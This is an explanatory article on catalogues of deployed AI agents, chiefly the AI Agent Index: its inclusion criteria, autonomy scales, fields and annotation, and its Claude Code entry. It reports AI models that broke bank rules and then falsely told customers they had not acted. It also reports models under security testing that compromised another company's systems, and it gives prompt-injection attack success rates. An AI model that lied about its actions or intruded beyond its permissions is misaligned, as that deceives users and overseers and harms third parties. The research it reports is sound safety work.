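# Catalogues of deployed AI agents and their documented safety features

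## What is a catalogue of deployed AI agents?

A catalogue of deployed AI agents is a record of agents that people can already use. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and using tools, with limited human direction. Such agents write and run software, fill in web forms and update a company's sales records. The catalogue's compilers set rules for which systems to include and collect the same items of information (fields) for each one: who makes the agent, which AI model it runs on, what it can do, when a person has to approve its actions, and what the maker has published about safety.

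The best-known catalogue is the AI Agent Index. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) described 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered 30 systems a year later, in more depth. Both teams worked from public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not run their own tests.

### From model to agent

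A foundation model is the large general-purpose model behind a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It takes in text or images and returns text. If someone wants a train ticket to Edinburgh on Friday for under £60, the model on its own can explain how to find a cheap fare, but the traveller still has to find and buy the ticket.

To turn the model into an agent, engineers put software around it, called scaffolding or a "harness". The scaffolding opens a browser and sends the model a picture of the booking page along with the traveller's request. The model returns a next step, such as clicking on Friday's date. The scaffolding performs the click and sends back the new page, and the cycle repeats until the ticket is in the traveller's inbox. The scaffolding also keeps a record of what has happened so far, and it determines whether the model can access the card details and whether a person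 must approve a payment. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for the user's approval at sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser, Comet, continues by itself once the user has started it.

"Deployed" means, roughly, that people outside the development team can use the agent for real work. Casper and colleagues mostly included agents that were sold as products or available as open source, while Staufer and colleagues required a publicly accessible product that works more or less off the shelf. Both sets of full inclusion criteria are stricter. The term is a little harder to apply to business software. For example, HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing tools, offers a kit called Breeze that customers use to set up their own agents. The resulting agent is a joint product of HubSpot and the customer, and neither can fully see what the other contributed.

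### Why agents get records of their own

Researchers had devised standard formats for documenting datasets and models before agents came to market. Casper and colleagues argued that none of these formats covered agents, and that agents bring risks of their own because they act directly. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running a harmful program it wrote, whereas an agent can run the program itself. In the railway example, a traveller advised by a chatbot that misread the date may notice the mistake before buying a ticket, but an agent that misread it would already have bought the wrong one.

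The other argument is that the same model behaves differently when given different tools and permissions. The evidence on how much its behavior differs is mixed.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with a 1,746-word operations manual. Four mid-sized models each handled 156 customer cases inside five different sets of scaffolding. In one, the model was given the whole manual. In another, it had to look up the rules with a search tool, and in a third, a second instance of the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 82.1% of cases correctly with the search tool and 93.6% with the reviewer, moving from last among the four models to first. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five. The test of whether the effect of scaffolding varies between models fell short of the usual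 significance threshold (p = 0.07), so Huyut calls that part of the result suggestive.

An exploratory analysis in the same study found that in 26% of the cases where a model broke a rule, it also falsely told the customer that it had not taken the action. Anyone reading only the conversation would have marked these cases as correct refusals.

Other measurements suggest a smaller effect, at least on average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both with direct questions and inside three kinds of scaffolding, for 60,112 scored evaluations in all. The type of scaffolding explained 0.5% of the variation in results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. But the effect varied widely between models. With a scaffold that splits a question into parts and hands them to several workers, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 percentage points on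 a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while Llama 4 gained 18.8 points on the same questions. Some of this is an artefact, because the splitting removed the multiple-choice options and so changed the question. The benchmarks also score answers rather than actions, so they are a weaker guide to a ticket-buying agent than Huyut's bank is.

Differences between harnesses can also be noise. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that almost all the reported gaps come from a single run of each combination, while ten runs of one unchanged set-up have differed by up to 6 points. Huyut's largest gap, 11.5 points, is wider than that, and every version was tested on the same cases, but it comes from one study set in one imaginary bank. The coding study did find real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, though the direction of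 those effects changed with the model.

Scaffolding can make a model safer or less safe, sometimes by a lot, or have no effect, so record-keepers can't estimate an agent's safety by applying a standard discount to the model's test results. Someone has to examine the model and scaffolding together. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) draws the same conclusion for scientific agents and recommends new safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the software coordinating them change.

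A list of models would also be too coarse to be very useful. Almost all the agents in the second Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot's Breeze and ChatGPT Agent both run on OpenAI's models, but Breeze works mostly inside a company's own databases while ChatGPT Agent works on the open web. The two would be hard to tell apart in a list of models.

### Catalogues and their neighbours

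People also keep several other kinds of list, which are hard to tell apart by name. They are easiest to distinguish by the question each one is used to answer.

| Instrument | Question it answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalogue | Which agents are in use, how do they work, and what have their makers published about them? | AI Agent Index |
| Transparency index | How much does each company disclose, indicator by indicator? | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
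| Incident database | What has gone wrong, and where? | AI Incident Database |
| Public register | Which AI systems or uses has a public authority put on record? | An official list kept by or for a government |
| Product directory | What is on offer? | AIAgentsList |

Despite its name, the AI Agent Index is a catalogue, unlike a transparency index, which is designed to produce scores. Casper and colleagues chose not to make it a scorecard, partly because they feared that developers would game the scores.

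An incident database starts from an event instead of a product, and sometimes nobody can tell which product was involved. For example, Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running record of agent activity on the public internet, has an October 2026 entry about what may be an agent searching five archives of historical newspapers, with both the model and the operator listed as unknown. An incident database can also include only events that someone has noticed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a security evaluation that OpenAI's researchers ran with too few safeguards in the summer of 2026, during which the models under test compromised another AI company's systems. Other developers then searched for and found similar incidents that they had previously missed or kept to themselves.

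Of these catalogues, only public registers are backed by an authority. Casper and colleagues proposed that regulators or standards bodies take over maintaining indices like theirs, or merge them into registers of AI models. Product directories are the least selective. AIAgentsList advertises more than 600 entries, but that figure includes AI tools as well as autonomous agents. Researchers still find it useful, and Casper and colleagues used it as one source of candidates for their index.

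### The Index so far

The first edition had fifteen authors, from MIT, Stanford, Harvard, Warwick, the École Normale Supérieure Paris-Saclay and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They gathered material from August 2024 to January 2025 and published in February 2025, describing agents as of 31 December 2024. They wanted to find out which organisations develop agents, in which domains people use them, what infrastructure agents need, how people evaluate them, and what guards against harm. They intended the edition to help users learn what an agent can and cannot do, developers see what others had released, auditors decide what to test, policymakers find evidence for rules, and the public understand agents better.

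Casper and colleagues called their index the first public database of its kind. Iyer (2025), in the Tech Policy Press article *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, also knew of no equivalent for agents. Iyer noted that developers had been more open about capabilities than about safety in both this index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Leon Staufer, a master's student at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led the second edition. Five of its nine authors had worked on the first. Yawen Duan of Concordia AI, one of the four new authors, led the work on Chinese agents. The data go up to 31 December 2025. The University of Cambridge announced the results on 20 February 2026. The authors revised the paper in May, and it appeared in June in the proceedings of FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness, accountability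 and transparency in computing, held that year in Montreal.

Some of the AI Agent Index's figures changed after it was announced. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, reported that 198 of the 1,350 fields had no public information and that five agents had known security incidents or concerns. The index's website later listed 227 fields as empty, and the revised paper names eight agents with incidents or concerns. News coverage from February 2026 may therefore contain outdated figures.

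The index shrank from 67 systems to 30 because Staufer and colleagues tightened the criteria to focus on highly autonomous products with a large public or commercial footprint. Of the 30, 24 had launched or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. The researchers also rewrote the questionnaire, and only 9 fields are unchanged from the first edition, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. Most differences between the two editions therefore reflect changes in what the researchers looked at, so comparing percentages across them is risky.

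No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but this fits the schedule of both earlier editions, which closed their data on 31 December and came out the following February. There also seems to be no direct rival. The closest work is a study of the tools agents use. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) evaluated 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. A tool lets an agent do something such as send an email or query a database. Many agents can share one tool, so the total does not show how many agents exist or how any particular one is set up.

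It is harder to establish how much the intended readers use the Index. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the second edition, so some people who set research agendas know of it, but a citation is weak evidence that the Index influenced anyone's decisions.

### Transparency and safety

The safety fields in the Index record what outsiders can find out about an agent's safety. They therefore measure transparency, and a dangerous agent can still do well on them.

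Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only one of the 30 agents for which Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields. It is also one of the eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. They found the least information on the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI, with one field each, and of these two only Manus is on the list of incidents. More complete entries are more likely to list incidents partly because one of the eight fields records them, so a publicised security flaw makes an entry more complete. Incident counts are also an imperfect measure of danger, because security researchers probably spend more time on well-known products.

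An agent with an almost empty entry may still be safe. For example, a small firm could publish nothing about a harmless assistant that only reads a calendar. Larger firms may run tests and keep the results private. Casper and colleagues acknowledged this, as only 36% of the developers they contacted replied. Staufer and colleagues label information they could not find separately from safeguards they confirmed were absent.

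Disclosure is still worth recording because most people who have to judge an agent, whether they are buying it, regulating it or letting it into their website, have little else to go on. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that without proper disclosures "vulnerabilities may only come to light when they are exploited". Published test results give people outside the company a chance to find weaknesses before that happens, but a catalogue entry can't guarantee that anyone will look for them or that the developer will fix them.

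## Which systems count as agents for a catalogue?

Anyone compiling a catalogue of agents needs a rule for what to leave out, but there is no agreed definition of an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) notes that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. Philosophers often require a capacity to act intentionally, which can't be established from a product page.

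Casper and colleagues declined to choose an existing definition of an agent or write their own, as did Staufer and colleagues a year later. According to the AI Agent Index website, Casper's team cared mainly about effects on society, so they looked for criteria that would capture systems with potentially significant impacts. This avoids the philosophical argument, but someone still has to decide whether each product qualifies.

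### Four properties

Both teams drew on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), in which Alan Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and describe it by four properties:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without precise instructions for how to do so. "Get me to Edinburgh on Friday for under £60" is enough.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation. Software that pays for the ticket scores higher here than software that recommends one.
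- **Goal-directedness:** it behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective, for instance by trying a second website when the first has sold out.
- **Long-term planning:** it works out how to approach a problem, makes a plan and carries it out step by step.

The words "as if" let a cataloguer judge behaviour without deciding whether software can want anything. Casper and colleagues required a combination of the four properties "to some significant degree", so a system could be weak on one and still be included. They published no scores for the individual properties.

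### The 2024 test

The first edition used a flow chart of five questions to decide which systems qualified. A candidate had to be a named system, which ruled out the simple baseline agents that researchers build to try out a benchmark. The opening question was whether the system could handle many different kinds of task and whether its degree of agency was "meaningfully higher" than that of ChatGPT-4o.

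ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 version of the chatbot, could hold open-ended conversations, follow instructions customised by the user, and search the web and summarise what it found. Many readers had used it, which made it a convenient point of comparison. But "meaningfully higher" has no precise measure, so two careful people could disagree about a borderline product. Casper and colleagues rejected IBM WatsonX and the customer-service products Talkdesk and Vonage AI Virtual Assistant for not meeting this standard. They rejected MentatBot, which proposes solutions to requests for code changes, because its range of tasks was too narrow. They were not entirely strict about range, since they also listed a few systems for niche uses, such as LinkedIn's recruiting agents.

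The next three questions were about real use. A product qualified if it was deployed for commercial or other consequential purposes. An open-source system qualified if people could use it off the shelf, or with very minor changes, to do economically valuable work and it was competitive with other tools. ReAct, an influential research design from 2022, failed this part.

The last question let Casper and colleagues include a system that did not strictly fit if they had another compelling reason to track it, such as its influence on the state of the art. They used this discretion only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner. o3 is a slightly awkward choice because it is a reasoning model, and they had otherwise excluded models themselves. They left out Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, because it launched in January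 2025, just after the cutoff.

### Five levels of autonomy

Staufer and colleagues dropped the comparison with ChatGPT and used a scale published by Kevin Feng and colleagues for the autonomy part of their test. Feng, the lead author, also worked on the second edition of the Index. He and his colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the role left to the user.

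| Level | User's role | What the user does | Examples as of June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | Plans the work. The agent acts only on request or after approval. | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit the agent's output or take over at any point. | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, and requests changes instead of taking over. | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
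| L4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions. | Manus, Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off switch. | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, model, tools and computer are the same at every level. At L1 the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At L2 the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before they divide up the tasks. When the agent hits a paywall, it asks what to do. At L3 the agent does most of the work, but checks its references with the user and asks which areas to explore further. At L4 the agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and interrupts only for things like a password or final approval of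 the report's format. At L5 the user sends the request and eventually receives a report.

Only the user's role changes in this example, so Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision. It then has less agency but more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for advice.

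*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the scale to sort companies' internal agents by risk. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a better-known scale of this kind.

Other scales use the same words in a different order, so readers need to know which scale a level comes from. Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI", one of the schemes compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3. Those words describe the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's. An AI consultant waits for someone to call on it, but a user acting as a consultant waits for the agent to ask for input. Product names can also be confusing, because OpenAI's Operator is an L2 agent, not an L1 "operator" system.

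Feng and colleagues also proposed a way to measure autonomy. An evaluator would first run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually increase a user's help until the agent reached a chosen success rate, and set the level by how much help it needed. Staufer and colleagues instead assigned levels from public material, so an L4 in the Index reflects how a product appears to work rather than how much help it needs.

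### The 2025 test

A system had to meet all four agency criteria, at least one impact criterion and all three practicality criteria, as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| Part of the test | Criterion | What the system needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency (all) | Autonomy | At least L2 |
| | Goal complexity | At least three autonomous tool calls, made reliably, from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions |
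| | Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools |
| | Generality | Ability to handle underspecified instructions and adapt to new, related tasks |
| Impact (any one) | Public interest | 10,000 searches, or 20,000 GitHub stars for an open-source project |
| | Market significance | A developer worth at least $1 billion |
| | Developer significance | A developer on one of four lists of prominent AI companies |
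| Practicality (all) | Public availability | A publicly accessible product, not an internal tool or limited preview |
| | Deployability | Works with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise |
| | General purpose | Can do general tasks in practice, however the company advertises it |

A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a search or saving a file. Write access means the agent can change something, not just read it. GitHub stars are bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects. The four lists are the companies in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the signatories of two sets of safety commitments, one of them Chinese.

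The first part still includes versions of Chan and colleagues' properties. Generality includes underspecification, goal complexity includes planning, and the requirement for write access makes directness of impact something a researcher can look up. The main change is that strength on one property can no longer make up for weakness on another.

The autonomy criterion is inconsistent, however. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* defines the minimum in two ways and treats them as equivalent. The first is Feng and colleagues' L2, at which user and agent plan and work together. The second is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's (2025) "intermediate" level, at which an AI system must perform most tasks independently and rely on people for critical decisions. That is closer to Feng and colleagues' L3, at which the agent "plans and executes most tasks". A product that barely reaches L2 would therefore meet the first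 definition but probably not the second.

The researchers selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. When a case was unclear, they filled in the whole entry before deciding whether to include the system. Their appendix lists every candidate but gives no reasons for individual rejections, so readers have to infer some of them from the criteria.

### Five products under both tests

ChatGPT could not have passed the 2024 test, which required a system to have more agency than ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a mode introduced in July 2025 that combined Operator's remote browser with the company's deep-research tool, a terminal for running code, and access to services such as Google Drive. This mode would almost certainly have passed the 2024 test, since it can act on websites, while ChatGPT-4o could only search them. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry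 rates it L2 to L4.

Ordinary ChatGPT has a separate entry, which is harder to justify. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry rates it L1 to L2 and notes that it always returns to the user for further instructions. The rating covers all of a product's modes, and only the top of the range has to reach the minimum, which ChatGPT's just does. But under "action space", the field for what an agent can do, the annotators recorded only text and images returned to the user, which does not look like write access to a computer. The entry also lists support for MCP, so perhaps the researchers had in mind a version of ChatGPT connected to outside tools. In that case the action-space field is incomplete; otherwise, ChatGPT should have been left out.

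**Claude Code** is a simpler case, with doubt only about its purpose. Anthropic first released it in February 2025, too late for the first edition. It can edit files and run commands, and it meets all three impact criteria, with a peak of 348,625 searches in a month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer then valued at $183 billion. Anthropic advertised it as a coding agent, but Staufer and colleagues included it because a program that can write and run code can also do general work, such as sorting a folder of invoices.

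**GitHub Copilot** originally suggested code as a programmer typed. It would have struggled to meet the 2024 criterion on directness of impact because a person accepted each suggestion. Copilot has since become more agentic, but the rule on specialised tools has tightened. Although Feng and colleagues put GitHub Copilot Agent at L3, comfortably above the 2025 minimum, Staufer and colleagues excluded it as a narrow, coding-only tool. One of their search prompts gives some idea of how they drew the distinction. It asked for coding agents that support MCP and can take "non coding actions as well". They don't explain which of these Copilot lacked.

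AutoGPT, an open-source project for building autonomous agents, is in neither edition. Casper and colleagues classed it as a development framework without a flagship agent of its own. A year later, Staufer and colleagues considered it among 95 candidates and also left it out. The most likely reason is their new deployability criterion, which separates ready-to-use agents from frameworks, but they don't confirm this.

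IBM's watsonx seems to have gone from too little agency to nearly the maximum in a year. Casper and colleagues rejected "IBM WatsonX", but the second edition includes watsonx Orchestrate, a product in the same family for building business agents. Its entry in the AI Agent Index rates it L1 while a customer is designing an agent and L4 to L5 once the agent is running. IBM first released Orchestrate in March 2024, so it already existed when Casper's team was choosing systems. It has since added support for two protocols that didn't exist at its launch, MCP and Agent2Agent, the second of which is for communication between agents.

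The change in the rule probably explains most of the reversal, though. The first edition excluded kits for building agents unless they came with a qualifying agent. The second edition has a category for business platforms, and its researchers rated the most capable agent a customer could easily build with each one. Orchestrate would fail the L2 requirement if they judged it by its design screen instead.

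### How much the cut-offs matter

Staufer and colleagues do not explain why they chose thresholds of three tool calls, 10,000 searches and $1 billion. The thresholds are arbitrary in the sense that making three tool calls is not importantly different from making two, but any cutoff on a continuous quantity has this problem. It matters more whether different thresholds would produce a different list.

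IBM, Microsoft and Google would meet the impact criterion on company value alone, so the search threshold matters only for smaller developers. The three-call minimum is low by current standards. *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, Digital Watch's report on a study of Anthropic's usage data, describes top users letting Claude Code work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Raising the minimum to five or ten calls probably wouldn't remove agents like Claude Code, although it might exclude ordinary chatbots.

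The qualitative criteria probably decide more cases than the numerical ones. Devin, a software-engineering agent from Cognition, was a candidate in 2025, and Feng and colleagues had placed it at autonomy level L4. It was left out, most likely because it specialises in code. ChatGPT was included, at L1 to L2, so the Index is not a list of the 30 most autonomous agents.

### Rating the most capable version

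Rating a platform by its most capable agent makes sense. If a customer can remove the approval step with a few clicks, an assessment of the version with that step will miss the riskier agents that people can deploy. Feng and colleagues used similar reasoning when they proposed "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

Rating agents by the highest autonomy level they can reach exaggerates the autonomy of typical use. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval of actions by default, but its agents reach L5 when a customer sets them to start automatically. Staufer and colleagues reduce the problem by recording defaults and giving ranges of levels. Counting L5 agents from the tops of those ranges will still give a larger number than counting from the defaults, and neither count shows how many customers use each setting.

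The limited evidence on usage suggests that people move towards the top of the range. Digital Watch reports that experienced Claude Code users increasingly let it proceed without checking each action. They also interrupt it more often when something looks wrong, so they are still supervising it.

Developers can also make an exceptional setting the default. When the researchers compiled the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the program asked permission to edit files or run commands unless the user chose otherwise, and they rated it L1 to L4. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review actions by default for subscribers on several plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another approach when an action is blocked. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the check caught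 more dangerous commands than manual review did.

A rating of the most autonomous setting was a better guide to that change than a rating of the default would have been. But "L1 to L4" could describe Claude Code both before and after the change, even though the typical user's experience is quite different. The new arrangement also fits the scale poorly. An agent that works around a blocked action without asking resembles L5, but its user can still interrupt and redirect it, and an L5 user cannot. Feng and colleagues' scale also has no separate level for an automated reviewer that takes over approvals.

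### Company size as a measure of impact

Two of the three impact criteria concern the developer rather than the agent. A little-used agent from a billion-dollar company can pass this part of the test, while a start-up outside the four lists has to show that people are searching for its product or starring its code. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this favours well-funded companies and established products.

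Choosing agents by search figures alone would favour consumer products, because few people search by name for an agent inside a company's sales software, even if thousands of employees depend on it. Company value is a rough substitute for usage data, which developers rarely publish. It is a better guide to how many people an agent could reach than to how many it does reach.

Selecting agents partly from the developer lists could make safety disclosure look slightly more common in the Index than it is elsewhere. Companies that have signed safety commitments, or that researchers already assess for transparency, seem more likely than others to publish safety documents. The effect is probably small, because many of these companies would qualify on value alone.

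### Whether the criteria define "agent" anyway

One could object to the claim that neither team defined an agent, because a list of conditions that a system must meet to appear in an "AI Agent Index" works much like a definition. The second edition comes especially close to defining one. In an answer on the AI Agent Index website, its team declines to propose a new definition but characterises agents as systems with autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality.

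They have a partial defence, because only one of the three parts of their test concerns agency. GitHub Copilot Agent failed on scope, and an internal company tool would fail on availability, but both can still be agents. The defence does not cover the agency criteria. Casper and colleagues rejected IBM WatsonX because it had too little agency, and it is hard to see how a team can decide that without at least an unwritten definition of an agent.

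## What does an entry record, and how is it filled in?

The second edition of the AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each of its 30 agents, or 1,350 cells in all. The filled cells average 14 words. Readers can browse them as a table on the index's website, where each agent also has its own page, or download them as a data file.

### The fields

Four fields hold the figures the researchers used to decide on inclusion. The other 41 fall into six categories.

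| Category | Fields | What the researchers record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion criteria | 4 | Search volume, GitHub stars, the developer's value, and whether it is on a list of prominent AI companies |
| Product overview | 8 | Name, the developer's own short description, release date, advertised use, price, users, website, type of agent |
| Company and accountability | 8 | Developer, legal entity, place of incorporation, for-profit status, parent company, governance documents, AI safety framework, compliance with standards |
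| Technical capabilities and system architecture | 8 | Model, documentation, what the agent can observe, what it can do, memory, user interface, user roles, which components are open |
| Autonomy and control | 5 | Autonomy level, approval requirements, monitoring of the agent's actions, emergency stops, usage statistics |
| Ecosystem interaction | 4 | How the agent identifies itself to people and to websites, which technical standards it supports, how it behaves on the web |
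| Safety, evaluation and impact | 8 | The eight safety fields below |

When Staufer and colleagues report how much safety information is missing, they count only these eight fields, which make 240 cells across the 30 agents:

1. Technical guardrails and safety measures
2. Sandboxing and containment approaches
3. What types of risks were evaluated
4. (Internal) safety evaluations and results
5. Third-party testing, audits, and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses)
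6. Benchmark performance and demonstrated capabilities
7. Bug bounty programs (rewards for outsiders who report security flaws) and vulnerability disclosure
8. Any known incidents or reported vulnerabilities

The grouping is a little odd. The benchmark field mostly covers how well an agent does its job, so a developer can fill a safety cell by publishing a coding score. The fields for the company's AI safety framework and for emergency stops are in other categories, so neither affects the safety count.

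The first edition, by Casper and colleagues, had 33 fields, including one for additional notes. Apart from the four inclusion criteria, 16 of the 2025 fields are new, 9 are unchanged, and 16 come from older fields that the team modified, split or merged. The team deleted 8 other older fields. Unlike the first edition, the new form records whether an agent tells people that it is an AI, whether it follows websites' rules for automated visitors, and whether there have been any known incidents.

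The 2025 form is less detailed about outside testing than the 2024 form, which had three fields for external red-teaming: who did it, what access and methods they had, and what they concluded. The 2025 form has a single field for all third-party testing, and the instructions for that field cover the scope of the tests and the organisations involved, but not the findings.

### Filling in a cell

Seven of the nine authors did the annotation. Each handled certain categories of fields for all 30 agents, so the same person would judge, for example, every agent's sandboxing. This helps keep the standard consistent, but one person's strict or lenient reading affects every agent, so comparisons between agents should be more reliable than totals.

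The annotators used only public sources, such as documentation, help pages, company blogs, terms of service, videos from developer conferences, and the "trust centres" where companies post security certificates and reports of penetration tests. Under the annotation guide, they were to cite a source for every cell, with a link to the exact passage or a timestamp for a video. The team archived every web page it linked to, so readers can still check a claim after a company rewrites the page.

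Annotators could open an account and look around an agent's interface, but they did not run experiments, such as sending an agent to a website to see how it identified itself. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. An entry could therefore omit a safeguard that was in the public code but not in the documentation.

At least one other annotator then reviewed each cell. The team found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 cells and settled them by discussion.

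Next, the team used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to check for remaining mistakes. For each cell, the team's program gave the model the field's definition, the current annotation and a list of known sources, and told it to search the web for primary sources about that product. In a second request, the program told the model to turn its findings into a proposed annotation with citations, a confidence rating and a note of any discrepancy. An annotator then compared the two versions, checked the model's sources and amended the cell if necessary. The team left the final decision to people, but acknowledged that automated collection might let it cover more agents.

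The team also emailed each developer a view-only link to the draft on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. It promised to keep the correspondence confidential. The website has a form for later corrections.

### "None found", "None" and "Not applicable"

Annotators marked a cell "None found" if they found no public information, "None" if they confirmed that the item was absent, and "Not applicable" if the field was irrelevant to the agent. These labels can overlap. For example, Claude Code's entry has "Not applicable" under parent company, but "None" would also have worked because Anthropic has no parent.

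The guide also included two working markers, "TODO" for cells to revisit and "UNSURE" for information that might exist somewhere. Because "UNSURE" covered the doubtful cases, annotators were to enter "None found" only when they were confident that the information didn't exist. The published definition is weaker, meaning only that a search found nothing. How much a reader can infer from "None found" also depends on how likely the developer was to publish the information if it had any.

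"None" means different things in the two editions' data files. In the 2024 edition, Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available, so a "None" from 2024 may be equivalent to a "None found" from 2025.

The second edition also blurs its distinction between "None" and "None found". In a chart of all 1,350 cells, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* uses the same grey for both. The AI Agent Index website describes all 227 grey cells as cells for which the team found no public information, but some may be confirmed absences.

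### The Claude Code entry

Staufer and colleagues print the full entry for Claude Code as their sample because it has no "None" or "None found" cells. This makes it far from typical, but it shows what a complete entry is based on.

Much of an entry is simple description. The entry for Claude Code records that the agent keeps its memory in text files and that the user can choose any Claude model to run it. The user sees a summary of the model's reasoning and a to-do list, and can stop the agent at any time. Some cells are still rough notes. On the AI Agent Index page for Claude Code, the price cell has only the numbers 20, 100 and 200, while the paper adds dollar signs and the names of the subscription plans. Four of the five cells on autonomy and control have no link to a source, perhaps because the annotators could see the answers in the program.

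The annotation guide required annotators to describe the agent rather than the model inside it. A test of a foundation model alone would not count as a test of the agent "unless properly contextualized", a phrase the guide does not define. Several cells in the Claude Code entry fit this rule poorly. Two of them, on how the agent identifies itself to websites and how it behaves on them, describe Anthropic's web bots in general, so they don't establish what Claude Code does when it fetches a page.

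The rule matters more for the eight safety cells. Four of them cite the same document about a model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Safety field | What the annotators cite |
| --- | --- |
| Guardrails | Product documentation |
| Sandboxing | Product documentation |
| Types of risk evaluated | The Opus 4.5 system card's section on agentic misuse |
| Internal evaluations | The same section |
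| Third-party testing | A prompt-injection benchmark in the same system card |
| Benchmarks | The same system card |
| Bug bounty | "Yes", with a link |
| Known incidents | A cyber espionage campaign, with a link |

The sandboxing cell follows the rule best. It describes a command that isolates Claude Code's access to files and the network, and a restriction that lets the program write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. The guardrails cell correctly includes Claude Code's own permission system, but it also quotes a passage about blocked websites and confirmations before purchases, which seems to fit a browser agent, such as Anthropic's Chrome extension, better than a coding program.

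The two cells on evaluations are arguably about the agent, even though they cite a model's system card. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 the standard Claude Code tools and made 49 malicious requests, such as asking for help with malware, ten times each. The model refused 77.80% of the time. Anthropic then added instructions and a reminder, shown whenever the model read a file, to consider whether the file was malicious. Refusals rose to 97.35%, and the model's success rate on 61 harmless or borderline requests rose from 93.07% to 96.52%. Anthropic said it would use both the instructions and the reminder in Claude Code.

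This is fairly close to a test of the product people use. It also supports the guide's rule, because text in the scaffolding changed the refusal rate by almost 20 percentage points without a change to the model. But the result applies only to Claude Code running on Opus 4.5. With the same additions, the older Opus 4.1 refused 84.29% of the malicious requests.

The cell on third-party testing is harder to defend. It cites a benchmark that Gray Swan, an outside research partner of Anthropic, built from attacks that had worked against several models. Gray Swan measured how often the attacks succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The testing was external, but it covered tool-using models rather than Claude Code with its permission requests and sandbox.

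Another test in the system card is closer to what Claude Code does. Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the target, against Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Without additional safeguards, the success rate for an attacker with 200 attempts was 10.0% when the model used extended thinking and 17.5% when it did not. However, Anthropic seems to have run this test itself, so it wouldn't clearly count as third-party testing either.

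Staufer and colleagues treat this evidence inconsistently. They credit Claude Code with information on all eight safety fields but do not list it among the three agents with documented third-party testing. They also include it among four agents with agent-specific system cards, but say elsewhere that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one. This is most likely because Anthropic puts its tests of Claude Code inside reports on its models, so how to classify it depends on whether a section of a model's card counts. The problem will probably recur, since Anthropic again included a section on malicious use of Claude Code in a system card from May 2026.

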